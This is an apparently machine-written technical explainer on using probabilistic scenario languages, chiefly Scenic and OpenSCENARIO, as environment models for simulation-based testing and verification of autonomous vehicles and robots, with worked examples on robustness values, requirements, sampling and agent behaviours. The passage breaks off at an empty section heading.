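# Probabilistic scenario languages as environment models for testing and verifying autonomous systems

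## Why testing an autonomous system needs a model of its environment

A scenario language is a formal notation for the surroundings of an autonomous vehicle or robot: the place it moves through, the other agents there and how they act, the weather and the sensor conditions. Two prominent examples are Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions, and OpenSCENARIO, a pair of standards from the industry association ASAM. Engineers use such a language to write an environment model, a formal description of everything outside the system under test that can affect it. A simulator, which computes how a physical situation changes over time, then turns the model into test runs. The vehicle under test is called the ego, a term that ASAM's *Terms and definitions* reserves, in tests of automated driving, for the vehicle that the system under test controls.

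### The closed loop

An autonomous system's actions affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. When a car brakes, it changes its distance to everything ahead and what its camera will record a moment later, and it may change what other drivers do. A spam filter has no such loop, because its verdict on one message does not affect the next. Recorded traffic cannot reproduce the loop, because it does not respond to the software under test. If the software brakes half a second earlier than the car that made the recording, the images still show the road from the original car's position.

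Some perception errors are hard to judge from a single image because their importance depends on how the system acts on them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, describes a simulation in which a car, the ego, had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the ego began its lane change once the estimate fell below 15 m. The toolkit varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the ego's cruising speed and reaction time. When the broken-down car was orange, the network missed the cones in front of it, and the ego changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car.

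So "the car is safe" is an incomplete claim. Suppose the ego approaches a junction at 10 m/s and another car has stalled across its path. The ego must stay more than 5 m from that car. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it travels 5 m plus 10 m, or 15 m, before stopping. If the stalled car comes into view at 25 m, the ego stops 10 m short of it, which satisfies the rule. If a parked van hides the stalled car until the ego is 18 m away, the ego stops 3 m short and breaks the rule. The software is the same in both runs. "This car keeps its distance" is true of junctions of this kind with a clear view of more than 20 m and false of the others, so the claim is neither true nor false until someone states which junctions it covers.

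Formal verification, which checks designs against mathematically stated requirements, includes a model of the environment in its problem statement. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) list three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment, and a property Φ. The verifier reports whether S satisfies Φ in E and, if not, typically provides a counterexample, an execution that violates Φ.

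The controller on its own is an open program because it needs sensor data from outside. Connecting it to an environment model, so that each supplies the other's inputs, produces what *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a closed program, which one can run or try to prove things about. In simulation-based testing, the simulator connects the two. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) writes this setup as a function, s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances, meaning everything the environment is free to vary during the run, and s is the resulting sequence of states. In the junction example, x is a single number, the distance at which the stalled car comes into view.

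Writing the environment model E is the hard part. For a device driver or a cache protocol, engineers can usually let the environment do anything that a few constraints allow, including things that never happen in reality. A system that passes in that environment also passes in the real one. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over to rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model in which other cars may do nearly anything would produce an overwhelming number of bug reports about traffic that never occurs. A model that is too narrow creates the opposite problem. *Sciduction* (2012) notes that incorrect environment modelling can cause verifiers to miss bugs.

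### Scenes, scenarios and the operational design domain

A scene is the arrangement and properties of all objects at one moment. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, define it as a snapshot of the stationary surroundings, the moving elements, each actor's state and abilities, and the relations among them. They add that only a simulated scene can be complete, because any description of a real one comes from an observer's viewpoint and has gaps and errors. A scenario is a scene and how it develops over time, or a family of such developments. A trace is the sequence of states recorded during one run, simulated or real.

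The scenarios worth testing are limited to the system's operational design domain, the specific conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to operate, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Draft United Nations rules on automated driving required manufacturers to describe this domain, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The responsible UN forum has since approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

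A domain description specifies much less than an environment model. "Urban junctions, daylight, dry road" allows for a stalled car and a parked van, but it doesn't mention either or specify how often they occur together. Fremont and colleagues propose writing the domain as one very general scenario and then looking for violations within it.

### Requirements as formulas

The property Φ needs the same precision as the environment. For vehicles and robots, engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a language of formulas about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". If d is the distance in metres to the crossing car, the junction requirement is

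always (d > 5),

with "always" ranging over the whole run. A formula of this kind, a precise condition on traces, is the safety specification.

Knowing only whether a trace satisfies the formula gives little guidance to someone looking for failures. The robustness value gives more, because it measures the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out the usual recursive rules. A comparison v ≥ ε has the value v − ε. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so the worst moment of the run determines the value. In the junction example, that moment is when the ego comes to rest. The run with a 25 m view scores 10 − 5 = +5, and the run with an 18 m view scores 3 − 5 = −2.

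The trace satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (2024) points out that a value of zero is consistent with either. If the ego stops at exactly 5 m, "d ≥ 5" holds and "d > 5" fails, but both have a value of zero.

A search program can use the value to choose which cases to try next. Between two passing runs, the one that scores +0.5 is probably closer to a failure than the one that scores +5, so the program tries more cases like it. Dreossi and colleagues found their orange car this way. But Corso and colleagues warn in their survey that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the others. They give a formula for aircraft that requires two planes never to be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. By the rules above, its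 value at each moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. For planes 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 110 vertically, that is 2,500, and it stays at 2,500 if the vertical gap shrinks to 90.

A negative value also does not necessarily mean an accident. If the specification requires the ego vehicle to stop at least 5 m short of an obstacle, stopping 3 m short gives a negative value even though the vehicle hits nothing.

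### One overtaking manoeuvre at four levels

Engineers describe scenarios in anything from a sentence to a full table of coordinates. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, sorted these descriptions into three levels, functional, logical and concrete, to suit successive stages of vehicle development. They thanked members of PEGASUS, a publicly funded German research project on automated driving, for discussions, and people often credit PEGASUS with the whole scheme. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) traces all four of today's levels to the project. But *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth level, "abstract", was first defined in 2021 and that OpenSCENARIO's constraint language adopted that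 definition in 2022.

At the functional level, a sentence describes an overtaking manoeuvre, such as "On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a car overtakes a slower car and returns to its lane." Experts can use this description to discuss the manoeuvre's hazards, but no computer can run it, and two readers may picture quite different manoeuvres.

An abstract scenario formally specifies what must happen but not how. In Bartocci and colleagues' version, the first car begins 10 to 20 m behind the second in the same lane. By the end of the first phase, the first car is one lane to the left. By the end of the second, it is 1 to 10 m ahead, and by the end of the third, it is back in the second car's lane, 5 to 10 m in front. The scenario specifies no speeds or map. A program can check whether a given trace fits the description, and a solver can search for traces that do.

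A logical scenario specifies a road, driver models and ranges for a list of parameters. For example, the slower car drives at 60 to 80 km/h, the faster one at 70 to 110 km/h, and the first gap is 10 to 20 m. The two speed ranges overlap, so some combinations contain no overtaking. Menzel and colleagues foresaw this problem and allowed numeric conditions between parameters, giving the example that the overtaking vehicle must be the faster one. Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners never adopted these conditions and that the standard left them out. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* warns that even ranges that look sensible can include impossible combinations.

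A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, such as speeds of 70 km/h and 90 km/h and an initial gap of 15 m. These values determine others. To finish 8 m ahead, with both cars 4.5 m long, the faster car must gain 32 m on the other, which takes about 5.8 seconds at a speed difference of 20 km/h. If the logical scenario had also listed the duration as a free parameter, a draw of 3 seconds would have been physically impossible at these speeds.

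A scenario can be "concrete" in two senses, and the difference matters in closed-loop testing. ASAM distinguishes scenarios that fix all attributes from those that fix every position at every instant. Suppose the ego is the slower car and brakes as the other cuts in. The final gap is then larger than 8 m, which only the first kind of scenario allows. A script that also dictates the ego's path can't test how the ego responds.

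The abstract level is useful when many vehicles interact. Neurohr and colleagues describe a tractor on a country road with three cars waiting to overtake and two cars oncoming. They find at least 360 variants, counting only the order in which the cars overtake, their order afterwards and which oncoming cars each one lets pass. A short abstract scenario covers them all, whereas a logical scenario would have to encode every variant in its parameters. However, deriving concrete scenarios from an abstract one requires solving constraints, which can be much harder than drawing values from a logical scenario's ranges.

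### One case, a set of cases, a distribution over cases

The conclusions a test can support depend less on the scenario's level of abstraction than on whether the environment model describes one case, a set of allowed cases, or a probability distribution over cases. A concrete scenario describes one case. An abstract scenario describes a set, as does a logical scenario that gives only ranges for its parameters. A logical scenario that also gives probabilities for its parameters, which Menzel and colleagues made optional, describes a distribution. A Scenic program always defines a distribution.

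An engineer who finds that the ego fails with an 18 m view can rerun that single case after each software change, but a pass gives no evidence about how the ego behaves with a 17 m view.

With a set, a tester can search for some x for which f(x) violates the specification. The literature calls this search falsification. Suppose the view at the junction ranges from 16 to 36 m. One failing run shows that the ego does not meet its requirement throughout the set, but even a thousand passing runs do not show that it does, unless a proof covers the remaining cases. In this example, arithmetic proves that the ego fails at 20 m and below, and nowhere else. Dreossi and colleagues did something similar with a real accident. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017, a left-turning driver hit an autonomous car that was going straight, while stopped traffic hid each from the other. The researchers wrote the crash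 as a Scenic program, varied the starting positions, and used the runs to work out how much warning a "smart intersection" would have to give. They sampled the starting positions at random, but aimed to find a warning long enough for the whole range.

Given a distribution over x, an engineer can estimate the failure probability, the chance that f(x) violates the specification. The engineer can also look for the most likely failure, which is often more useful than an arbitrary one. If every view from 16 to 36 m is equally likely, the ego fails with probability 4/20, or 20%. If views of 20 m or less occur at one in a thousand junctions, it fails with probability 0.1%. The two results differ by a factor of 200, even though the car and the support (the set of outcomes the distribution can produce) are the same. At the lower rate, a thousand simulated runs would produce one failure on average,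 so testers of mature systems often use importance sampling, in which they draw dangerous cases more often than these occur under the distribution and correct for this in the estimate.

A tool that receives only ranges still has to pick values from them, which introduces a probability distribution that its user may not notice. If the tool picks uniformly, the failure rate it reports is the rate under uniform sampling. Dreossi and colleagues tested a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, varying the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. These failures are good evidence that it has weak spots, but 3.8% is not an estimate of how often it would fail in use, because nobody had claimed that the test values were distributed as they are for real carts and poles.

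## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes

In Scenic, every range is a distribution. `Range(10, 20)` means that all values between 10 and 20 are equally likely, so a tool doesn't need to supply its own probabilities. The generated scenes may still follow a different distribution from the one the ranges suggest, because a program can also include requirements, and Scenic discards scenes that violate them.

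### A badly parked car

Fremont and colleagues introduce the language with a program that generates views of a badly parked car, seen from another car on the road. In the current syntax, the program is:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
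```

The `model` line loads a world model, a library containing everything specific to one simulator or field of application. This one is for Grand Theft Auto V, the video game used to render scenes as images. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the roads, curbs and cars come from the world model. The library defines `road` and `curb` as regions, which are sets of points, and `roadDirection` as a vector field, which assigns a direction to every point, here the direction of traffic.

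The world model also defines the class `Car`, which lists a car's properties and their default values. The default position is a uniformly random point on the road, and the default heading is the traffic direction at that point. The model is one of 13, chosen with equal probability, and the colour follows statistics on real cars. Scenic evaluates these defaults separately for each new object, so two cars get independent positions, models and colours. The line `ego = new Car` is therefore enough to define a distribution over scenes with one car. Assigning the car to `ego` makes it the viewpoint for the images.

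The next line sets the parking spot. `visible curb` is the part of the curb within the ego's view, and `on` picks a uniformly random point from it. The spot is an `OrientedPoint`, so it has a heading as well as a position. Its heading comes from the curb, which the world model aligns with the direction of traffic. `badAngle` is a random sign times a random size, which gives an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to either side.

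The last statement creates the parked car, with half a metre between its right side and the chosen point, and turns it by `badAngle` from the direction of traffic. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and on a street running east the car would be almost perpendicular to the road.

Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing ...` are called specifiers. Each one computes some of an object's properties and may depend on others. To leave half a metre beside the car, Scenic needs the car's width, which depends on its model. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its centre is 1.4 m from the point on the curb. The heading depends on the position, because traffic runs in different directions in different places. Scenic therefore has to compute the model, width, position and heading in that order. It finds the order by building a graph of the dependencies and sorting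 it, so the author can write the specifiers in any order. In an ordinary object-oriented language, the author would have to sample the model first, calculate the position from its width and pass both to the constructor.

Specifiers can conflict. For example, `left of spot` also supplies the spot's heading, but this is optional, so `facing` overrides it. Class defaults apply only where no specifier supplies a value. Circular dependencies cause an error, as in `new Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection`. The coordinates have no direction, so the car's position depends on its heading, but `facing roadDirection` makes its heading depend on its position.

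### Noise around a known scene

An engineer who has one interesting scene can write it with fixed values and add a `mutate` statement. Scenic then adds normally distributed noise to the objects' positions and headings, with default standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees. `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both standard deviations for the object `taxi`. Scenic adds the noise after running the rest of the program but before checking any requirements. Noise that moves the taxi therefore doesn't move a car placed 2 m ahead of it, so the gap between them varies.

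Fremont and colleagues used mutation to investigate an image in which a neural network had mistaken one car for three. They wrote several programs that each kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, was 33% on the original image. It was 80% when the car's model and colour varied, 63% with a little noise in its position, heading and colour, and 51% when only the background changed. The background therefore seemed to matter least. Further variants suggested that the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the error.

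The researchers then replaced a tenth of the network's training images with new images of close cars. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall, the share of cars that the network found, fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image, precision fell to 78.7%, so a program that varied the scene produced better training data, at least for this error.

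### What a requirement does to the distribution

A Scenic program makes random choices as it runs, and these choices give every possible scene a probability, or a probability density where values are continuous. This distribution is the prior. If the program contains moving agents, it also produces rules for their behaviour over time, but it generates the starting scene in the same way.

A `require` statement discards every run in which its condition is false. Scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1 gives the program's distribution. If R stands for all the requirements together, then for any scene that satisfies them,

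P(scene | R) = P(scene) / P(R),

and every other scene has probability zero. In statistical terms, the result is the prior conditioned on the requirements.

If a program sets `x = Range(0, 1)` and then states `require x > 0.5`, the prior density of x is 1 between 0 and 1. Half of the runs fail the requirement, so the density over the remaining values doubles to 2, and x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

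A requirement that links several random values can change the distribution of each in less obvious ways. Suppose x and y are drawn separately from `Range(0, 1)`, and the program requires x + y > 1. A run with x = 0.9 is accepted with probability 0.9, because y only has to exceed 0.1, while a run with x = 0.1 is accepted with probability 0.1. The density of x therefore becomes 2x, and its mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the definition of x is unchanged. The draws must be separate, so y can be defined as `resample(x)`, which draws a new value, but not as `x`, which reuses the same one.

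An author could easily miss this in the parked car example. Suppose the street is straight and the author adds a requirement that no part of the car may cross the curb. If the car is 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and turned by an angle θ, its farthest corner extends 2.25 sin θ + 0.9 cos θ metres from its centre towards the curb. The centre is 1.4 m from the curb, so the corner crosses it once θ exceeds about 13.5 degrees. The program still contains `Range(10, 20)`, but it never generates a car of this size turned by more than about 13.5 degrees.

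The new requirement also changes the mix of cars, even though it doesn't mention car models. A car 4 m long and 1.7 m wide can turn about 15.4 degrees before it crosses the curb. It satisfies the requirement 54% of the time, compared with 35% for the larger car. If the two are equally common in the prior, the smaller car makes up 61% of the generated scenes.

Scenic also automatically requires objects to lie inside the workspace, the part of the world that the world model covers, and not to overlap. Until version 3.0, it required them to be visible from the ego as well, unless the programmer switched this off. If a program created an ego and one other car and specified nothing else, the prior placed both cars at random across the whole map, and the visibility requirement kept only the runs in which the ego could see the second car. An ego with twice as much road in view was about twice as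 likely to pass, so the generated egos appeared more often at junctions and on wide roads.

If the author places the second car `on visible road` instead, Scenic draws its position from the road visible to the ego. Almost no runs fail, and the ego's position stays close to uniformly distributed over the map. The two programs can produce nearly the same scenes, but with different probabilities, so a system that performs poorly at junctions would fail more often under the first program.

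### Soft requirements

A programmer can use the statement `require[p] B`, in which p is a fixed number, when a condition B should hold in most scenes but not all. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, the tool enforces B with probability p, so B holds with at least that probability. Fremont and colleagues suggest using the statement for training data, for example to ensure that at least 90% of the images contain a car driving on the right-hand side of the road.

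Whether B really holds that often depends on when the tool tosses its coin. Let b be the probability that B holds in the prior. Suppose that the tool tosses once for each scene it generates, and sticks to the result however many candidates it then has to reject. With probability p it enforces B, and the finished scene is certain to satisfy it. Otherwise B holds with its usual probability b. Altogether,

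P(B) = p + (1 − p)b,

which is never less than p.

Now suppose that the tool tosses again for every candidate. A candidate that satisfies B always survives, while one that violates B survives with probability 1 − p. The share of survivors that satisfy B is

P(B) = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p)) = b / (1 − p + pb).

With p = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the requirement holds with probability 0.55 if the coin is tossed once per scene, but about 0.18 if it is tossed for each candidate. Tossing for each candidate breaks the guarantee of at least p whenever b is less than p/(1 + p), which is one third when p is 0.5.

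According to the *Scene Generation* page of Scenic's documentation, the tool randomly decides which soft requirements to enforce once per scene, before it samples any values. If the sampled values fail a check, the tool samples again but keeps the same set of enforced requirements. Rejections therefore don't change how often a soft requirement is enforced, so each one holds in generated scenes with at least its specified probability.

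Read literally, the semantics in Fremont and colleagues' paper gives the lower figure, because the coin toss is one of the random choices within a run, so discarding a failed run also discards its toss. The paper nevertheless concludes that B holds with probability at least p. That is correct for the procedure in the documentation but not for the literal definition, and anyone who reimplements the language from the paper could easily get this wrong.

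Even in the tool, p is only the minimum share of scenes that satisfy B. If B already holds in 60% of candidates, `require[0.9] B` raises that share to 96%. To get a share q, the author needs p = (q − b)/(1 − b), where b is the share of candidates that already satisfy B. In this example, a 90% share needs p = 0.75. Usually the only way to find b is to generate scenes without the requirement and count how many satisfy B.

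### How Scenic draws the samples

Scenic uses rejection sampling. It draws a complete candidate scene from the prior, checks the requirements and tries again if any of them fails. This works for requirements of any complexity, and the accepted scenes follow the conditioned distribution exactly. But Scenic discards every candidate that fails, so if a fraction a of candidates pass, it needs 1/a candidates on average for each scene. With five independent requirements that each pass one time in ten, it would need an average of 100,000 candidates per scene.

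To reduce the waste, Scenic first compiles the program into an expression forest, a graph with a node for every random expression and links to the expressions it depends on. The parked car's position depends on the spot and the car's width, and the width depends on the model. The sampler starts with the expressions that depend on no others, then moves to those that depend on them. Scenic can build this graph before any sampling because it forbids `if` statements and loops that depend on random values, except inside the behaviours of moving agents. This rule also limits how a program can vary the number of objects.

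Scenic uses the graph to recognise certain geometric patterns and prune the space of candidates, cutting away parts where every candidate would fail. Containment is the simplest case. Suppose a car's centre is uniformly distributed over a region and the whole car must lie on the road. Let r be small enough that a circle of radius r around the centre always fits inside the car's outline. Scenic shrinks the road by r on every side and draws centres only from what is left. A car centred in the removed strip would be partly off the road, because part of its circle would be. Scenic would have rejected that candidate anyway, so removing the strip does not change the final distribution.

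On a road 7 m wide, with r = 0.9 m, this pruning removes about a quarter of the candidates. Some bad ones remain, because a car standing sideways near the edge can stick out past it. Scenic therefore still checks every candidate.

Pruning by orientation applies when two objects must be close together and at a certain angle to each other. If two cars must face opposite ways within 40 m, Scenic can ignore any stretch of one-way street that has no oncoming traffic within 40 m. Pruning by size applies when the objects need more room than a road has. Three lanes of cars do not fit on a narrow road, so Scenic keeps only the parts of it that are close enough to a neighbouring stretch for some of the cars to be there instead. Pruning by reachability applies to scenarios that unfold over time. A car that must enter a junction within 10 seconds and never exceeds 12 m/s has to start within 120 m of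 it.

All the reasonable scenarios that Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred candidates per scene, which took a few seconds. Pruning could reduce the number of candidates by a factor of three or more. The language's designers chose these scenarios, and other people's could need more candidates and time. Rejection sampling would never end if a requirement were impossible, or if it required two continuous quantities to be exactly equal, which has probability zero. By default, Scenic's `generate` function stops after 2,000 candidates.

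That limit can break the guarantee for soft requirements. Suppose that B holds in one candidate in 10,000 and the program contains `require[0.5] B`. When the tool enforces B, it has only an 18% chance of finding a suitable scene within 2,000 attempts. A script that calls the function again after each failure gets B in about 15% of its scenes instead of 50%.

A program's author can also declare a parameter external, in which case it need not have a fixed distribution. An outside tool, such as the VerifAI testing toolkit, chooses the parameter's value and may use the results of earlier simulations to search for values that cause failures. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of runs that fail no longer estimates the probability of failure under any distribution the author wrote down.

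### From flat rectangles to solid objects

Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. That was adequate for most driving, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, an example from *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa et al., 2023). The robot's rectangle overlaps the table's, so Scenic counted the overlap as a collision and rejected the scene. Robot vacuums often clean under tables, but every such scene had probability zero unless the program's author switched off the collision check.

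Scenic 3.0 gives objects precise three-dimensional shapes, which it can load as meshes (surfaces made of many small polygons). It uses these shapes to check that objects don't collide and that they lie inside their regions. Mesh calculations are slow, so Scenic handles the easy cases with quicker tests, which can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster. To decide whether an object was visible, Scenic 2 checked only whether the corners of its bounding box were within the viewer's field of view, so it could count a car behind a wall as visible. Scenic 3.0 traces rays from the viewer to the object and accounts for anything in the way. The user can set the density of the rays, but if there are too few, they may miss a small or distant object.

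In Scenic 3.0, an object's orientation consists of yaw, pitch and roll, measured from a parent orientation, which may be that of another object or a sloping surface. Some phrases that were clear in two dimensions became ambiguous in three. For example, an aeroplane "facing toward" a runway might only be turned toward it, or might also have its nose tipped down at it. Scenic 3.0 therefore uses `facing toward` to set only the yaw, and adds the specifier `facing directly toward` to set the pitch as well.

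The specifier `on` now places an object's base point, by default the middle of its underside, because placing a chair's centre on the floor would sink half the chair into it. `on` can also adjust a position that another specifier has already set. For example, given `new Chair below cube, on floor`, Scenic finds a point beneath a cube in mid-air and then projects it down onto the floor. Either specifier could supply the chair's parent orientation. Scenic resolves such conflicts with numbered priorities, and here `on` has priority over `below`, so the chair stands upright even when the cube is tilted.

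Vin and colleagues used these features to test the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, in simulated rooms with chairs tucked under a dining table and a coffee table in front of a couch. The robot had to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. The researchers wrote versions of the program with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations of each. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys rose. With 16 toys, the robot failed in 11 of the 25 runs (44%), which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

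The upgrade also changed the meaning of some existing programs. In version 3.0, according to Scenic's release notes, objects no longer have to be visible from the ego by default. The program with an ego and one unspecified car can now put them at opposite ends of the map, unless its world model restores the old setting. Scenic also used to ignore the taxi's size in `left of taxi by 3`. It now accounts for that size, which moves the new car by half the taxi's width. Version 3.1.0 fixed a bug that made objects on road shoulders and inside junctions face due north by default instead of along their lane or turn.

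A failure rate from a Scenic program therefore means little without the Scenic version number. The latest release, 3.1.1, is dated May 2026 on PyPI, the index of Python packages. A converter and a two-dimensional compatibility mode help users run old programs, but the mode does not reproduce version 2 exactly. Scenic's porting guide advises users who need identical behaviour not to upgrade.

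## How other road users and agents are made to act over time

A parked car needs only a position and a heading, but one that pulls out as the ego approaches also needs rules for when to move and how to drive. In Scenic, the user writes these rules as a behaviour, a program that chooses an agent's actions while the simulation runs. A behaviour can check where the ego is, so the ego's driving can change what the other agents do.

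### Behaviours

Scenic divides time into short steps. This behaviour for the parked car is adapted from Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial:

```
behavior PullOut(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

`wait` makes the car take no action in the current step. Scenic pauses the behaviour while the simulator computes the next step, then resumes it from the same point. The loop repeats until the ego is within 15 m. `do` then starts another behaviour, a lane follower from Scenic's driving library. The lane follower is also a loop, which computes throttle and steering settings at every step and issues them with `take`. A loop without `take`, `wait` or `do` would never return control to the simulator, and the simulation would stall.

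An author can limit how long a behaviour runs. `do FollowLaneBehavior() until (distance from self to intersection) < 10` ends lane following when the agent comes within 10 m of an intersection, and `for 5 seconds` sets a time limit. An agent whose behaviour has finished takes no more actions in that scenario.

Scenic runs all agents' behaviours in parallel. According to its *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios*, Scenic first collects every agent's actions for the current step. It then passes them to the simulator, which advances by one step, and reads back the new positions and speeds. Every agent therefore bases its actions on the same state of the world.

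Behaviours read this snapshot directly from the simulator, so by default the agents have perfect sight and react within one step. For example, the parked car can respond to the ego even if a lorry stands between them. An author who wants a driver to look up late or overlook a cyclist has to program that.

### A driver with priorities

A more capable driver follows its lane, passes slow cars and avoids collisions. The tutorial's version, with the two thresholds turned into parameters, is:

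```
behavior Drive(gap=20, warning=5):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToNextObstacle() < gap:
        do PassingBehavior()
    interrupt when self.timeToCollision() < warning:
        do CollisionAvoidance()
```

The car starts by following its lane. At every step, Scenic checks both `interrupt` conditions, and the one lower in the program has priority. Collision avoidance can therefore interrupt passing, but not the reverse. When an interrupting behaviour finishes, the car resumes what it was doing before. If it braked halfway through passing, it finishes the pass and then goes back to following its lane. An `abort` statement makes the car leave the whole `try` block instead.

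The thresholds can interact in ways the author did not intend. Suppose the time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, a 20 m gap leaves 6.7 seconds, so the car begins to pass. At 6 m/s, the time to collision falls below 5 seconds once the gap is less than 30 m, so the car starts avoiding a collision before it has tried to pass. The same happens at any closing speed above 4 m/s, so the car may overtake less readily than the author wanted.

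`try` blocks can be nested, and the outer block's interrupts take priority. An author can therefore put `Drive` in a library and wrap it in a behaviour that brakes for five seconds when the car enters a certain area, without editing `Drive`.

Authors can also combine whole scenarios. In an example from Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*, `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` runs two copies of a scenario in parallel, which creates two parked cars at different distances from the curb. Two `do` statements on successive lines run one scenario after the other. `do choose` picks one scenario at random, with optional weights, from those whose preconditions hold. If a jaywalker has weight 1 and a red-light runner has weight 3, the jaywalker appears with probability 1/4 at junctions with traffic lights and every time on other roads, where the red-light scenario is impossible. How often jaywalkers appear therefore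 depends on the map as well as the weights.

### Requirements on whole runs

A `require` statement can also apply to a whole run. For example, `require eventually ego in intersection` discards every run in which the ego never reaches a junction. For more complicated conditions, the user can write a monitor, a function that runs alongside the behaviours but controls no agent. An example from Fremont and colleagues records whether cars A and B have entered a junction and rejects the run if car C enters before both have done so. Since version 3.0, a monitor has no effect until a `require monitor` statement activates it.

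These requirements define which runs belong to the scenario, while the safety specification defines what the ego must do in those runs. If a user put the ego's rule to stay more than 5 m from another car into a `require always` statement, Scenic would discard every run in which the ego broke the rule, and the remaining runs would contain no violations of it.

Scenic can also discard failures in a less obvious way, through a behaviour's invariants, which are conditions that must hold while the behaviour runs. For example, Fremont and colleagues give a lane follower the invariant that its car is on the road. If the ego hits this car and pushes it off the road, the invariant fails and Scenic by default rejects the run, including the crash. To keep such runs, the scenario's author has to catch the error and specify what the car does next.

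After rejecting a run, the tool must either retry from the same starting scene or sample a new one. Before version 3.0, Scenic's `simulate` function by default tried up to 100 runs from the same scene. Suppose that two starting scenes are equally common, and that random choices during the run satisfy a requirement every time from the first scene but only one time in ten from the second. Conditioning on the requirement should leave the second scene in 1/11 of the accepted runs, or about 9%. With 100 attempts per scene, both scenes almost always produce an accepted run, so the second scene's share is about 50%. Scenic now makes one attempt by default and needs a new scene after a rejection, which gives the correct 9%.

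### From a program to a distribution over traces

Running a Scenic program produces an initial scene and a policy. The policy maps the history of past scenes to the agents' next actions, and may make random choices. Scenic contains no physics, so the simulator must compute the resulting trajectories. The same throttle setting, for example, moves a lorry and a sports car differently. By contrast, ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* for OpenSCENARIO's constraint language defines which traces a scenario accepts, but not how a tool should choose the next step.

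To get a trace, the policy has to run together with the ego and the simulator. Let e₀ be the initial scene and hₜ everything that has happened up to step t. At each step, the other agents take actions aₜ, the ego takes action uₜ, and the simulator produces the next scene eₜ₊₁. If the agents and the ego make their random choices independently, the probability of a trace τ is

P(τ) = P(e₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) × g(uₜ | hₜ) × F(eₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, uₜ) ],

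where ∏ₜ means multiplying over all the steps. The policy π gives the probabilities of the agents' actions, g those of the ego's actions, and F those of the next scene. Suppose that a starting scene has probability 0.2, that another car brakes with probability 0.3 at each step, and that the ego and the simulator are deterministic. A two-step trace in which the car brakes both times then has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018.

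The Scenic program defines P(e₀) and π. The ego's g may be a large neural network, and F is the simulator's physics code, which Scenic treats as a black box. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine π and F into one transition function in *ScenicProver*, a framework for verifying systems component by component. They assume only that they can simulate this function, which also has a hidden state for facts about the world that the trace doesn't record.

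In practice, nobody can calculate P(τ) for a realistic simulator, but each run is a sample from the distribution, so testers can estimate probabilities by counting runs. Because the simulator is a black box, requirements on whole runs are also slow to check. Unless pruning by reachability has already ruled out the starting scene, Scenic has to run the simulation to find out whether the requirement holds. A single run can take a minute or more, so if a requirement holds in one run in ten, each accepted run may take ten minutes of simulation.

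Scenic discards runs that violate a requirement and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as it does for scenes. But whether a run meets a requirement can depend on the ego. For example, a cautious ego might stop short of a junction whenever a fast car approaches. If the program requires the ego to enter the junction before the run ends, Scenic may keep mostly runs with slow cars. A bolder ego would enter in front of fast cars too, so the same program would test the two egos in different traffic.

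### Random choices made once or at every step

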